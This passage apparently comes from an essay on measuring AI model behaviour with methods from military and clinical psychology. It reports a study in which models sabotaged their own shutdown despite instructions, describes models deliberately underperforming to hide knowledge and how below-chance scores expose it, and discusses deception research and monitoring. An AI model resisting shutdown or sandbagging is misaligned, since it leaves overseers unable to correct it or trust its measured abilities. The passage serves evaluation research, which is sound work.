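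Developers have to trade one rate against the other, and can get it wrong. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure, and another version without them. Weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

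### The objection to human analogies

Comparing models with soldiers at all may seem misguided, because psychologists design their tests for people and calibrate them on people. An earlier paper, also titled *Position* (2025), argues that treating a model's score on such a test as strong evidence of a human-like trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is being tested.

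Describing a model's behaviour in human terms can also mislead researchers about its cause. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which models sabotaged their own shutdown even when told to allow it, which suggested a drive for self-preservation. Later investigators traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. A developer who accepted the first explanation might have tried to train away a wish to survive, when a clearer instruction would have reduced the sabotage more.

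The comparison between soldiers and AI models concerns methods of measurement and does not assume that the two have similar minds. A sample made up only of defectors is biased whatever their mental states, and an average over convenient conditions hides what happens under other conditions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) likewise argues that researchers can measure how an artificial system behaves without first deciding whether it is a person.

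To identify patients who deliberately do badly on memory tests, neuropsychologists give a recognition test with two options per question, so guessing should get about half of them right. Guessing would produce a score of 15 out of 50 or lower only about three times in a thousand, so a patient who scores that low probably knew many of the answers and avoided them. An evaluator could use the same arithmetic on a model suspected of hiding what it knows, without needing a theory of why it would do so.

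A tester has to choose which conditions to vary. Military analysts look at danger, comrades and pay because they know what frightens and binds people. A tester who borrowed their list might run thousands of tests on conditions that hardly affect a model. The number of turns since the last reminder made a large difference to Mythos 5, and no list of influences on soldiers would have suggested it. Voudouris (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recommends learning from research on animals, where scientists have studied for decades how tests built for one species mislead them about another.

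Gupta and colleagues would let researchers keep using words like "deception", but ask them to define the behaviour in each study and test more mundane explanations. They also ask researchers to say whether they have shown only that the behaviour occurs, that it has harmful effects, or what causes it. They accept that showing it occurs can be enough to justify monitoring a model.

The differences between soldiers and AI models are a strong reason not to apply findings about soldiers to models, but a much weaker reason not to borrow the methods used to study soldiers. For example, the loyalty of German infantrymen to their comrades is not evidence that copies of a model will support one another.
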